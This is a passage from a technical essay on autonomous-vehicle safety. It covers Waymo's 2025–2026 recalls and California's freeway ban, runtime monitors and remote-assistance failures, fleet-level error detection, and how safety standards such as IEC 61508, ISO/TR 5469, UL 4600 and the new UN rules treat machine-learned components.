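The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or injury. In one case, on 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

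California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the order took effect on 11 November but that the department did not announce it until 17 November. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. Waymo filed two more recalls two days after the department's announcement.

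| Filed | What the cars did | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update in November 2025 |
| 6 May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Interim limits based on maps and weather |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update in June 2026 |
| 19 November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a fix |
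| 19 November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Software update before the filing |

The Machine Record, a public register of incidents with commercial robots, notes one report that puts the number of vehicles in the November recalls at 3,871. That number matches the June filing, so the figure probably comes from the wrong recall. The June recall covered only fifth-generation systems that could drive on freeways without a driver, while the November recalls also cover the sixth generation.

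### Why a collision monitor misses these errors

The braking margin from the F-16 section was h = d − v²/(2b) − vτ. If a car is travelling at 65 mph in a closed lane with 200 metres of clear road ahead, brakes that can slow it at 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, it needs 76 metres to stop. That leaves a margin of about 124 metres, so the monitor lets the car continue. Entering a closed lane can even increase the margin, because closed lanes are often emptier than open ones. But if a worker stepped out from behind a parked truck 40 metres ahead, the car could not stop in time.

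School buses present the same problem at lower speeds. Suppose a car passes a bus at 10 m/s and a child steps out from in front of the bus, 5 metres ahead of the car. With the same brakes and delay, the car needs about 10 metres to stop and hits the child at about 8 m/s. Working sensors do not help if the bus hides the child until then. The law protects the child by making drivers stop whether or not they can see anyone.

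Engineers could make a collision monitor assume that somebody might step out from behind any large object, but the car would then have to crawl past every parked van. Traffic law is more selective, using flashing lights and cones to mark the places where hidden people are especially likely. A monitor that checks only distances and speeds cannot use these signals.

Detectors for unfamiliar inputs would not have helped much with the 2025 school-bus fault either, because the cars had recognised the bus and begun to respond correctly before they erred in weighing one goal against another. Such detectors might have flagged some of the closure signs that the cars failed to recognise, but only if those signs produced unusual features or an uncertain output.

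### Rules and closure data

Waymo's school bus update prioritizes staying stopped over clearing the way. A separate runtime monitor could enforce the same rule with a latch. Once the car had stopped for a school bus, the monitor would block every command to move until the lights were off and the arm was back in. Engineers could easily verify this logic, and retraining the prediction software would not change it. The latch would probably have prevented many of the 2025 violations, but cars that slowed without stopping would need a second rule.

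The monitor would still need a perception system to detect the lights and the arm. It would also need exceptions, for example when a police officer waves the car on or an ambulance needs to get past. With each exception, the software could let the car go by mistake. The 2025 fault came from a goal that resembles such an exception.

Cones are harder to write rules for. A rule against ever crossing a row of cones would not work, because workers also use cones to guide traffic across the usual lane markings, and passing cars knock some of them over. The system has to work out which side of the row is open, which is the kind of judgment engineers use machine learning for.

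Highway authorities know about planned closures in advance, so a company can remove the closed lanes from the map before a car sets off, and the car does not have to rely on its cameras to detect them. All six Phoenix incidents involved planned closures, and Waymo's June remedy included operational changes to identify them better. If the map still shows a closure that has ended, the car usually just takes a detour. A closure missing from the map is more dangerous, because the car then depends on its perception again. A map also cannot include a temporary roadblock that police create by slowing down in front of traffic.

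When neither software nor data is good enough, a company can shrink the operational design domain. Waymo did this with floods on the day of the incident and with freeways in November. These restrictions are crude, but they do not require the car to recognise anything difficult. The Austin school district had asked Waymo for a similar restriction, keeping robotaxis off the road while buses picked up and dropped off students, but Wilson reports that the company declined.

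### Checking the route as well as the path

Researchers have begun to extend runtime assurance from the next few metres to the whole trip. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, describe a monitor that checks each high-level command, such as a change of lane, before the car carries it out. It uses two sets of conditions. The first, S_p, requires enough distance to other vehicles, enough time before a possible collision and enough room at the edge of the road. The second, S_m, requires that the car can still pass every checkpoint, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal within its remaining budget. A command is acceptable only if

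(x̂ₜ₊ₖ, ẑₜ₊ₖ) ∈ S_p ∩ S_m for k = 1, …, H

Here x̂ is the predicted state of the vehicle, ẑ is its predicted progress through the trip, and H is the number of steps the monitor looks ahead. If any predicted step breaks a condition, a backup controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

Tsai and Hariri tested this in a simple motorway simulator. They inserted faulty commands that skipped a checkpoint, led into a restricted area or wasted too much of the budget, and ran each monitor 108 times:

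| Monitor | Successful trips | Detection rate for trip faults | Restricted-area violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Trip conditions, current state only | 44% | 41% | 0.29 |
| Collision conditions, predicted states | 48% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Simplex design with collision conditions | 44% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Trip and collision conditions, predicted states | 73% | 59% | 0.15 |

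The monitors that checked only for collisions and similar hazards detected none of the trip faults, because the faulty commands violated none of the conditions those monitors checked. The monitor in the second row detected many faults but did not improve the success rate, since it often intervened too late to save the trip, which shows the value of prediction. Tsai and Hariri also tried the full monitor with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and success rose from 28 to 75 percent in a smaller test of 36 runs per method.

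The backup controller limited the results. It had stepped in during all 30 of the unsuccessful runs analysed, and 24 of those runs involved a failure of basic driving safety. Needless interventions are also a concern, because in runs without faults the monitor rejected 1 to 11 percent of good commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. The success rates in that test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six runs per setting, so these percentages are rough.

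A monitor like this could have kept a car out of the Phoenix construction zones if they had been on the monitor's list of restricted areas. It would not have recognised an unlisted closure from the cones alone. The experiment tests what a car can do with correct information about where it may drive, which Waymo's cars sometimes lacked.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished updating its fleet, one of its cars stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The bus was on the other side of an undivided road with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus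 without injuring anyone.

In this case the car had stopped and asked for help, as a good monitor should make it do. The fallback then failed, because one wrong answer from a remote worker overrode the correct stop. This happened even though the worker's task was easier than that of Uber's operator in Tempe, since the car was stationary and the question was specific.

A wrong no sent the car past children boarding a bus, whereas a wrong yes would only have delayed an empty car until somebody corrected it. The system could therefore act on one person's yes but require a second person to confirm a no, though this would help less if both worked from the same unclear image. The car could also reject a no that conflicts with its own detection of flashing lights, but it would then sometimes wait for a bus that was only parked.

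Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, four of them before the robotaxi moved. This does not excuse the robotaxi, but it matters for judging the risk, and Waymo's Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. A driving network that learned from ordinary traffic could learn this habit too, unless its training corrected for it.

### Detecting errors across a fleet

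When a car's own monitors miss an error, people may still find it afterwards. Waymo discovered the first school-bus case by monitoring its fleet. Other evidence came from police citations, bus cameras and a video that a driver posted online. Evidence found after the first incident can still prevent later ones, because every car with the same software is likely to make the same mistake.

The freeway incidents show how quickly a shared error can repeat. Five cars entered construction zones on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 5 November. A fleet could respond by closing a stretch of road to all its cars as soon as one has trouble there, until a person has checked it. This requires no retraining, but somebody or something has to notice the first incident within minutes, and a car that has failed to recognise a construction zone may log the trip as normal. Simple signals could help, such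 as a car driving at speed in a lane that no other vehicle is using, though an empty road at night would cause false alarms.

Changing the software takes much longer. After the first school-bus case, Waymo took eight weeks to find the cause, write a fix, validate it and install it in every affected car. After the flood, it restricted driving the same day but had no final remedy when it filed the recall. A fleet operator therefore needs a quick way to limit driving while engineers work on the cause.

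### How hard it is to prove that a fix worked

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus recall had solved the problem. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix.

These incidents show that the hazard continued after the fix, but the fix may still have reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and the inquiry came almost a year later. If the rate of incidents had stayed the same, about 85 percent of them would have come after the fix, ignoring school holidays. "Most" could mean just over half, which would be consistent with a fall of about 80 percent in the rate. A complete count by date, with the number of buses the cars met, would allow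 a better estimate of the fix's effect.

Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to Wilson. In autumn 2025 its cars received 12 in about seven weeks. At that rate, they would have received roughly 30 more during term time between April and early November. If police and school districts kept issuing citations in the same way, the lack of new ones is good evidence of a large improvement.

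The fix could also have worked as intended without ending the violations. It addressed only cars that drove on to avoid blocking a priority vehicle, whereas the remote worker's answer caused the January incident. The hazard to the children at the bus stop was the same in either case, so a regulator has reason to count both kinds of violation.

The evidence for freeways is harder to interpret. Waymo listed 13 incidents over about five weeks in spring and 11 over about six weeks in autumn. The counts are similar, but the rate per closure passed may have risen or fallen. The first listed autumn incident came 14 weeks after freeway service resumed. If there were none in between, the June update would have seemed successful all summer.

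Engineers can check that new software handles recorded incidents by replaying them in simulation. But if they used the same incidents to develop the fix, a good result may not carry over to a bus at a different angle or a closure with fewer cones. They need to hold some cases back from development, as with tests of novelty detectors. They also need to repeat the old tests after every update, since the school-bus fault began with a change to prediction. Waymo released its school-bus fix with other improvements to driving around buses, which makes it harder to tell what effect each change had.

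Because these failures are rare, road tests again need many encounters to show that a fix works. Suppose the old software wrongly passed one school bus in 1,000. Cars running the new software would have to meet about 3,000 buses without a violation to show that it is better, and about 30,000 to show that it is ten times better.

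## What safety standards forbid, discourage and allow

Regulators cannot wait for new driving software to encounter 30,000 school buses before they approve it, so their decision depends largely on safety standards, which set out how engineers should design, test and monitor a system. The older standards assume that people write software to a specification, and one marks a use of artificial intelligence as "not recommended". Newer documents accept machine-learned components under certain conditions.

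### Levels of criticality

A safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how reliable a safety function must be. The levels range from SIL 1, which might suit traffic lights, to SIL 4, for systems such as electronic flight controls. Higher levels require more redundancy, more rigorous testing and stricter design rules, according to the National Academies.

These levels come from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. Cars and aircraft have their own standards and levels. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives approximate equivalents:

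| Failures per hour | IEC 61508 | Cars (ISO 26262) | Aircraft (DO-178C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | – | – | A |
| 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | D | – |
| 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | B and C | B |
| 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | A | – |
| 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | – | C |
| 10⁻³ | – | – | D |

The letters run in opposite directions, so D is the strictest level for cars and A the strictest for aircraft.

Engineers can calculate failure rates for hardware that wears out. For software, IEC 61508 instead lists techniques to use at each safety integrity level. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) explains that this approach assumes software has only systematic errors, which following the lists reduces to an acceptable level. That assumption does not suit a perception network, which still makes errors when developers have followed the lists correctly.

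### One row in a table

The software part of the standard, IEC 61508-3 (2010), lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" among its architectural techniques. Braband and Schäbe report that the standard marks it "not recommended" for SIL 2 to SIL 4. At SIL 1, according to *AI at work* (2021), it is "neither recommended nor not recommended".

The row covers only systems that use AI to predict, correct or work around their own faults, which the standard's explanatory part describes as very efficient. Braband and Schäbe argue that such repairs would make a control system unpredictable. A network that detects pedestrians is a planned function of the car, not a reaction to a fault, so the row does not apply to it. Even where the row applies, "not recommended" means engineers may use the technique if they justify it to the assessor.

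The next row in the standard gives the same mark to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system changes itself while running. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) treats this as the reason for the warning about AI. It also argues that current standards do not allow a design with an explicit probability of failing to meet a safety requirement, a restriction that would exclude almost every perception network. Braband and Schäbe propose instead to count a network's errors as random failures and give them a share of the system's failure budget. This is more practical but requires a trustworthy estimate of the error rate.

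IEC 61508 does not directly govern cars or aircraft, though it has influenced the standards that do. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to the railway software standard, whose table names machine learning. The amendment would clarify that the table mainly covers safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools.

### The third edition

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 was still current in December 2026. Voting on its replacement closed on 13 November, according to Genorma's standards catalogue entry *IEC 61508-3 ED3*. The 61508 Association says in *Standards Development* that it expects the new edition in early 2027. The catalogue entry's list of changes mentions guidance on "data driven systems" but not the row on AI, so it is unclear whether the new edition will keep that row.

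Part 1 of the new edition, on general requirements, is clearer. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists a clarification of how the standard applies to AI. The draft scope in *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, from the British standards body BSI, divides software into technology classes. The standard would cover Class I by itself, and Class II only with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It would not cover Class III software, although SILs can still apply to the hardware that runs it.

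According to the Serbian standards institute (ISS), Part 3 of that other document, *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, was still a committee draft in April 2026. The new edition may therefore be published before the requirements it needs for many neural networks are complete.

### Sorting uses and technologies

The classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report of 2024. India has adopted it without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI first by how directly it affects safety:

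| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automatic decisions | A network that triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A diagnostic function |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that tunes a braking controller |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool that helps develop a warning display |
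| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A planner that makes emergency braking less often necessary |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | An entertainment system |

It then sorts the technology by how well engineers can assure it. They can develop and review Class I technology entirely under existing standards. For Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, nobody knows of such methods. One component can contain technology from more than one class. For example, a network's code libraries may be Class I while the trained model is Class II or III.

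Existing standards are sufficient for Class I at every usage level, and for any class at level D. Class II at the other levels needs additional requirements, which engineers work out for each use. The boundary between Classes II and III therefore matters most, and it depends on whether the available methods are good enough. According to Ladkin's *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications is an open question. TR 5469 is non-binding guidance, so two companies could classify similar networks differently.

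### Safety cases for road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a more specific document for car makers. It builds on ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and on ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken but a situation exceeds the system's abilities, such as when a network misses a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 covers an AI component's safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring after release. Engineers combine the evidence in a structured safety argument.

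UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, is also based on such an argument. Its central requirement is a safety case, in which the company supports every safety claim with evidence and reasoning. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) explain that this suits machine learning better than lists of techniques for each SIL, because simple rules can hardly determine which measures a learned component needs. Engineers should therefore have to argue that their chosen measures are sufficient in the particular case.

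The United Nations has taken a similar approach. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the main requirements for manufacturers are an audited safety management system, credible test environments, a data recorder, and monitoring and reporting after release. The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

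These rules are not yet binding as a UN Regulation. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the regulation, provisionally numbered 185, will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected this to happen about a month after the vote. A parallel text, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), also requires a safety case and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. Guidance on what counts as evidence was still in draft, with a revision due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

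### Aircraft

ASTM F3269, published in 2017 and revised in 2021, is a standard for runtime assurance in aircraft. He and Schumann explain that it treats every output of the AI component as unassured, even when the inputs are trustworthy, and relies on a separately certified monitor. The standard suits the AI-flown F-16 better than the taxiing aircraft, whose monitor first needed an independent source of position data.

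The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses the learned component itself. It classifies AI by how it shares work with people. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI works with a person as a team, and Level 3 AI acts with limited or no supervision. These levels are different from those used for driver assistance in cars. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper now in its second issue, covers only the first two levels and is not binding.

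Under EASA's earlier guidance of 2021, as summarized by He and Schumann, applicants should define the range of inputs from which they choose training data, and check the data and its labels. They should also give "quantifiable generalization guarantees", meaning numerical limits on how much worse the model may perform on new data. If this evidence and the model's explainability are insufficient, they must add other protection, such as a monitor.

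SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are preparing a fuller process under the joint name ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gives a target publication date of June 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether they met it. EUROCAE also plans a separate gap analysis for reinforcement learning, due in June 2027, so reinforcement-learning agents like those on the X-62A will probably need more than the first version provides.

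### Learning during operation

The documents are strictest about components that keep learning in use. EASA's guidance assumes that a model has finished learning before approval, so it does not cover a controller like the one on NASA's F-15. Because continued learning moves a component away from the behaviour that engineers tested, TR 5469 allows learning in operation only at usage level D, where the AI cannot affect the safety function.

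A company can still collect data on the road, retrain a network at its offices and test the new version before release. TR 5469 distinguishes such managed updates from a robot adjusting its own weights.

The rule conflicts with one advantage of runtime assurance, which is that the primary controller can keep learning behind a proven monitor. Learning changes how often the monitor has to intervene, and TR 5469 gives a change in the demand on a safety system as an example of level C. Read strictly, the rule therefore forbids learning in flight even behind a proven monitor. That seems too cautious when the proof covers every command, but reasonable when engineers have only measured the monitor's success rate, because that rate can fall as the controller changes.

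### Dividing a requirement between a network and its monitor

Suppose the target is at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, and the network makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 hours. The monitor and backup must then contain all but 1 in 10,000 of these errors.

That share must be a share of the network's actual errors, since the same fog may confuse both the network and the monitor. To show it by testing alone, the monitor would have to handle about 30,000 of the network's dangerous errors without failing once. At one such error per 1,000 hours, the car would have to run for 30 million hours. A monitor simple enough to verify by proof avoids most of this testing.

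ISO 26262 has formal rules for such a division. Engineers may split a level D requirement into two level B requirements, for example, or assign level D to the monitor and develop the other component under ordinary quality management. Both options require the two parts to be sufficiently independent. A learned planner with a radar-based monitor might qualify, but a camera network whose monitor uses the same network would not.

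### A pedestrian detector under two documents

TR 5469 includes an example similar to a camera network that detects pedestrians and can trigger emergency braking, and assigns the network to usage level A1 and Class II. Engineers must then list the properties that matter for safety and find evidence for each. They have to show how they specified what a pedestrian looks like, whether the network works on images that fall between its training examples, whether it can detect a change of conditions, whether small changes to an image alter its output, and how far its confidence can be trusted.

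As part of this evidence, engineers record how many images they used, which kinds of people, weather and places the images contain, and how they divided the images between training and testing. They also need a policy for labels, and in one example from the report, two people label each image independently and a third checks a random tenth of the images. A complete specification is difficult, according to the report, because "pedestrian" must include a person in a wheelchair. The crash in Tempe showed that it must also include a person pushing a bicycle.

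Under UL 4600, the company would start with a claim about the whole car, for example that it poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians where it operates, and then divide it into smaller claims. At 50 km/h, with braking at 6 m/s² and a total delay of half a second, the car needs 23 metres to stop, so one smaller claim would be that the network detects people while they are at least 23 metres away. Others would be that the brakes respond in time, that needless braking is rare, and that the company will notice if any of these claims stops being true after release.

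Test results can support the first claim with a number. If the network detects the pedestrian in time in all of 3,000 separate test encounters, the miss rate is below 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. If a car needs this braking once every 10,000 hours, this rate means less than one miss in 10 million hours. The calculation is valid only if the tests resemble real encounters, including those at night and in rain, so the company must also argue that they do.

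TR 5469 guides engineers in assessing a neural network's properties, while UL 4600 also requires them to connect those properties to what happens on the road. Neither sets a limit on how often the network may fail to detect pedestrians.

### When the detector may only add braking

The requirements change if the car already has a conventional radar braking system that meets its safety target alone. The network may then request more braking, but it can never cancel or reduce what the radar system commands. A small program can enforce this:

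b = max(b_r, min(b_n, b_max))

Here b_r is the braking that the radar system commands, b_n is what the network requests, and b_max is the most braking the network can cause. Whatever the network requests, b is never less than b_r. Engineers can verify this line by ordinary methods, as long as the network runs separately and cannot delay the program.

If the network misses a pedestrian, the car is now as safe as it would be without the network. TR 5469 assigns usage level C to AI that clearly provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. The engineers still need suitable requirements for a Class II network, but the basic safety argument no longer depends on its miss rate. In the UL 4600 safety case, the claim about detection at 23 metres now applies to the radar system.

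Needless braking remains a hazard, and the safety evidence must concentrate on it. If a million cars each drive an hour a day and the network brakes hard for nothing once every 10,000 hours, the fleet has 100 such events a day. Limiting the network's braking to 3 m/s² makes these events less dangerous but also reduces the benefit of braking when it is needed. In the example above, where the radar system has missed a pedestrian 23 metres ahead, the car would hit her at about 35 km/h instead of stopping.

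The classification also depends on how the company later uses the network. If the company sells the car with a cheaper radar because the network works well, the network becomes part of the safety function and returns to level A1. The same happens if the network is allowed to cancel braking, even for a good reason. Synergistic Simplex, which uses learned lane detection, is an example.

### Do the standards block safer systems?

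One criticism of strict standards is that they keep out systems that are already safer than human drivers. If Waymo's figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes is right, delaying such cars until engineers can explain every error would allow many avoidable crashes. The National Academies recognise this drawback and note that setting the tolerable risk too low can hold back innovation.

The criticism describes the standards for cars poorly. IEC 61508 does not ban learned perception, and Waymo's driverless taxis are already in service. The UN regulation uses a competent human driver as its benchmark and does not require perfection. A lack of common rules can also delay a good system, because manufacturers have to meet each country's requirements separately.

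Aviation standards do keep out many learned components, but commercial jet travel is already very safe. The National Academies calculate from the 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets that a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. A network that drives better than a person could still be far less reliable than the flight software it would replace. The criticism is more persuasive for small drones and for aircraft whose pilots have few other protections, because they are less safe to begin with.

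### Does a good process establish a failure rate?

The opposite criticism is that a company can follow every procedure and still not know how often its system fails. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about conventional software. Braband and Schäbe quote a warning from a draft of UL 4600 that conformance "is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle". The draft also specified what a company must argue but not how, so a thorough, well-written safety case can still be wrong. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the UN draft, notes that the UN draft also avoids a single performance figure.

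Defenders can reply that requiring a figure would not help if nobody could show before release that a system meets it. Braband and Schäbe put the experience needed to show this at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and doubt that companies can easily accumulate so much. By following procedures, developers also find mistakes that a crash count would reveal too late, such as missing training data or a braking delay that leaves no time to stop.

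This reply justifies process requirements, but they do not replace measurement. The pedestrian example shows that a safety case can include a failure rate and the assumptions behind it. Monitoring and reporting under the UN regulation could then test those assumptions in use. How much this helps will depend on whether regulators require companies to state the expected rate before release, and restrict the system if the actual rate is higher.
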